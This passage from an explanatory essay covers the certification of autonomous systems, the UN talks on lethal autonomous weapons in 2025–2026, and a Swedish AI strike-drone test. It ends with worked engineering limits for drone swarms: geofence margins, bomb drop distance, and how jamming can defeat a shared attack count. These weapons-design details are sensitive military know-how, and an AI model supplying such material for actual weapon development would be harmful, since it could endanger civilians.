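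Autonomy blurs this division because the machine makes some of the decisions that a trained person used to make. Training authorities know how to examine sailors but not the data behind an AI model, and equipment authorities can't certify such a model the way they certify ordinary software. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", with its own specialists. They don't expect every system to pass, and they question whether some tasks need autonomy.

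Their proposal was still hypothetical when they published it, and they were testing it in interviews with duty holders, commanders and engineers. Some of those conversations may be difficult, since in 20 interviews with people from the ministry and industry, most participants confused automated systems, which follow fixed rules, with autonomous ones.

A robot team may need a fourth category, certifying how the robots share information and divide up work. The two robots that used different reports about a blocked corridor could each hold a roadworthiness certificate and a driving licence and still leave room 2 unsearched.

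Spayne and colleagues also want autonomy to be adjustable, so that people can take back more of the work when a situation becomes difficult. This would suit the operators in the tunnel trials, who took over when the route became harder. But each level of autonomy then needs its own evidence. For example, a safety case for one operator supervising ten robots under directed autonomy would not cover that operator driving all ten remotely.

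### Should unpredictable weapons be banned?

Countries have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the convention's expert group, would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should also restrict which types of targets a weapon can attack on its own, where, for how long and how many times. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during the attack. The draft left states to set all the actual limits.

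This prohibition was about effects, so it wouldn't automatically have covered a swarm just because its movements were hard to foresee. For example, a swarm might choose its routes unpredictably but reliably attack only radar stations inside a marked area. A swarm that followed a fixed route but couldn't tell a tank from a tractor would be much more dangerous to civilians, even though its movements would be easier to predict.

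A later draft, from July 2026, also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported keeping both rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), arguing that together they put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The argument is strong because commanders must judge before an attack whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which they can't do without knowing what the weapon will hit.

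The ICRC wanted to go further and allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. A weapon sent to attack the bus during that trip might arrive after the bus had returned to civilian use. Better image recognition would not help, because the bus would look the same. The ICRC also wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

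Opponents of new binding rules also have serious arguments. The United States and Russia have long said that existing law already applies to these weapons, so an indiscriminate attack is just as illegal when a machine carries it out as when a human gunner does. The United States has also argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians. If so, a broadly worded ban could leave armies using less accurate weapons. According to an unofficial UN transcript of the September 2026 talks, Türkiye insisted that references to human judgment and control set no legal standard beyond existing law. It added that they should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

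A treaty requiring weapons to be "predictable" would also be hard to apply, because no weapon is completely predictable. Unless the treaty specified what people must be able to predict, and how well, each country would decide whether its own weapons complied. A weapon that moves predictably is also easier for an enemy to avoid or shoot down.

These arguments support defining the requirement more than dropping it. Negotiators could require predictable effects without prescribing routes, and could also require tests in the conditions where an army plans to use the weapon. Under existing law alone, it may become clear only after an attack has gone wrong that nobody could foresee the weapon's effects.

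### What the negotiators agreed

Delegations received a revised draft on 3 September 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Two days later, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

According to the Washington Post report that Tan summarises, US and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the text on the last day of talks, including the requirement that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the deletions included a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends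 with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final text understated the progress made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

A review conference in Geneva in November had to decide whether to negotiate. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

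*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording became weaker. Early in the week, most countries backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on the last night, the protocol had become "an instrument" that would still include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to mentioning either and to the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status undecided. Løvold supports a treaty and calls this a setback. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

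Talks can therefore continue, but any binding rule will need the agreement of the two countries that resisted it. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as countries did with landmines and cluster bombs. That would probably produce stronger rules, but they would not bind countries that stayed out. For now, engineers designing a drone swarm have no new international limit to test against, so they have to work from the existing law of war and national policies.

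### A limit that engineers can check

A Swedish test shows what such a limit might look like. In January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone using AI from Scaleout flew over a test range at Karlskoga. It found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that people set the mission's parameters and started it, and that a standby pilot never had to take over. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) notes that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person.

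*Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes the drone as needing no external communications, but InternetUA reports that it stayed connected throughout the exercise. Both can be true if the drone chose its target without using the link and the team kept the link for safety. In that case, the test showed that the drone could select a target using its onboard computer, but not what it would do if it lost contact.

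The Swedish drone would probably count as an autonomous weapon under the UN drafts, even though people had set its limits, because it chose among several objects itself. The chair of the UN talks distinguished between a particular group of targets that people have picked, such as one formation of tanks, and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses.

If the map marks where the drone may attack, engineers can turn that boundary into a requirement and test it. They can track the drone with ground cameras, place a target it would normally attack just outside the boundary, and see whether the drone attacks it. They can't test "the drone attacks only appropriate targets" in the same way, because testers would first have to agree on which targets are appropriate.

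Even a boundary on a map needs a safety margin to keep a drone from crossing it. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It travels 20 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking. If its position could be wrong by 10 metres, it has to start reacting 70 metres inside the boundary.

A drone can stay inside its permitted area and still drop a bomb that lands outside it. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb released from a height of 50 metres at 10 metres per second lands about 32 metres ahead of the release point, and the blast reaches beyond that. The requirement should therefore limit where the explosion can do harm, which is closer to what the UN draft meant by limiting a weapon's effects. That limit would still not protect a civilian vehicle inside the area, so someone has to check before the attack that the area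 is suitable, and then that it hasn't changed since that check.

A team of drones needs another limit, because a shared limit on attacks can fail when the drones lose radio contact. The UN draft described an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons", so ten drones that share targets could count as one system with one limit on its number of attacks. Suppose the commander allows three attacks and each drone carries one bomb. If the drones keep count by radio and an enemy jams the signal, each drone's count may still be at zero when it attacks, and the team could carry out ten attacks.

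Before take-off, the commander could prevent this by giving only three of the drones permission to attack. A tester can then jam the radios and count the attacks. But if one of those three crashes, the team loses an attack, because it can't safely pass the permission to another drone without a radio link.
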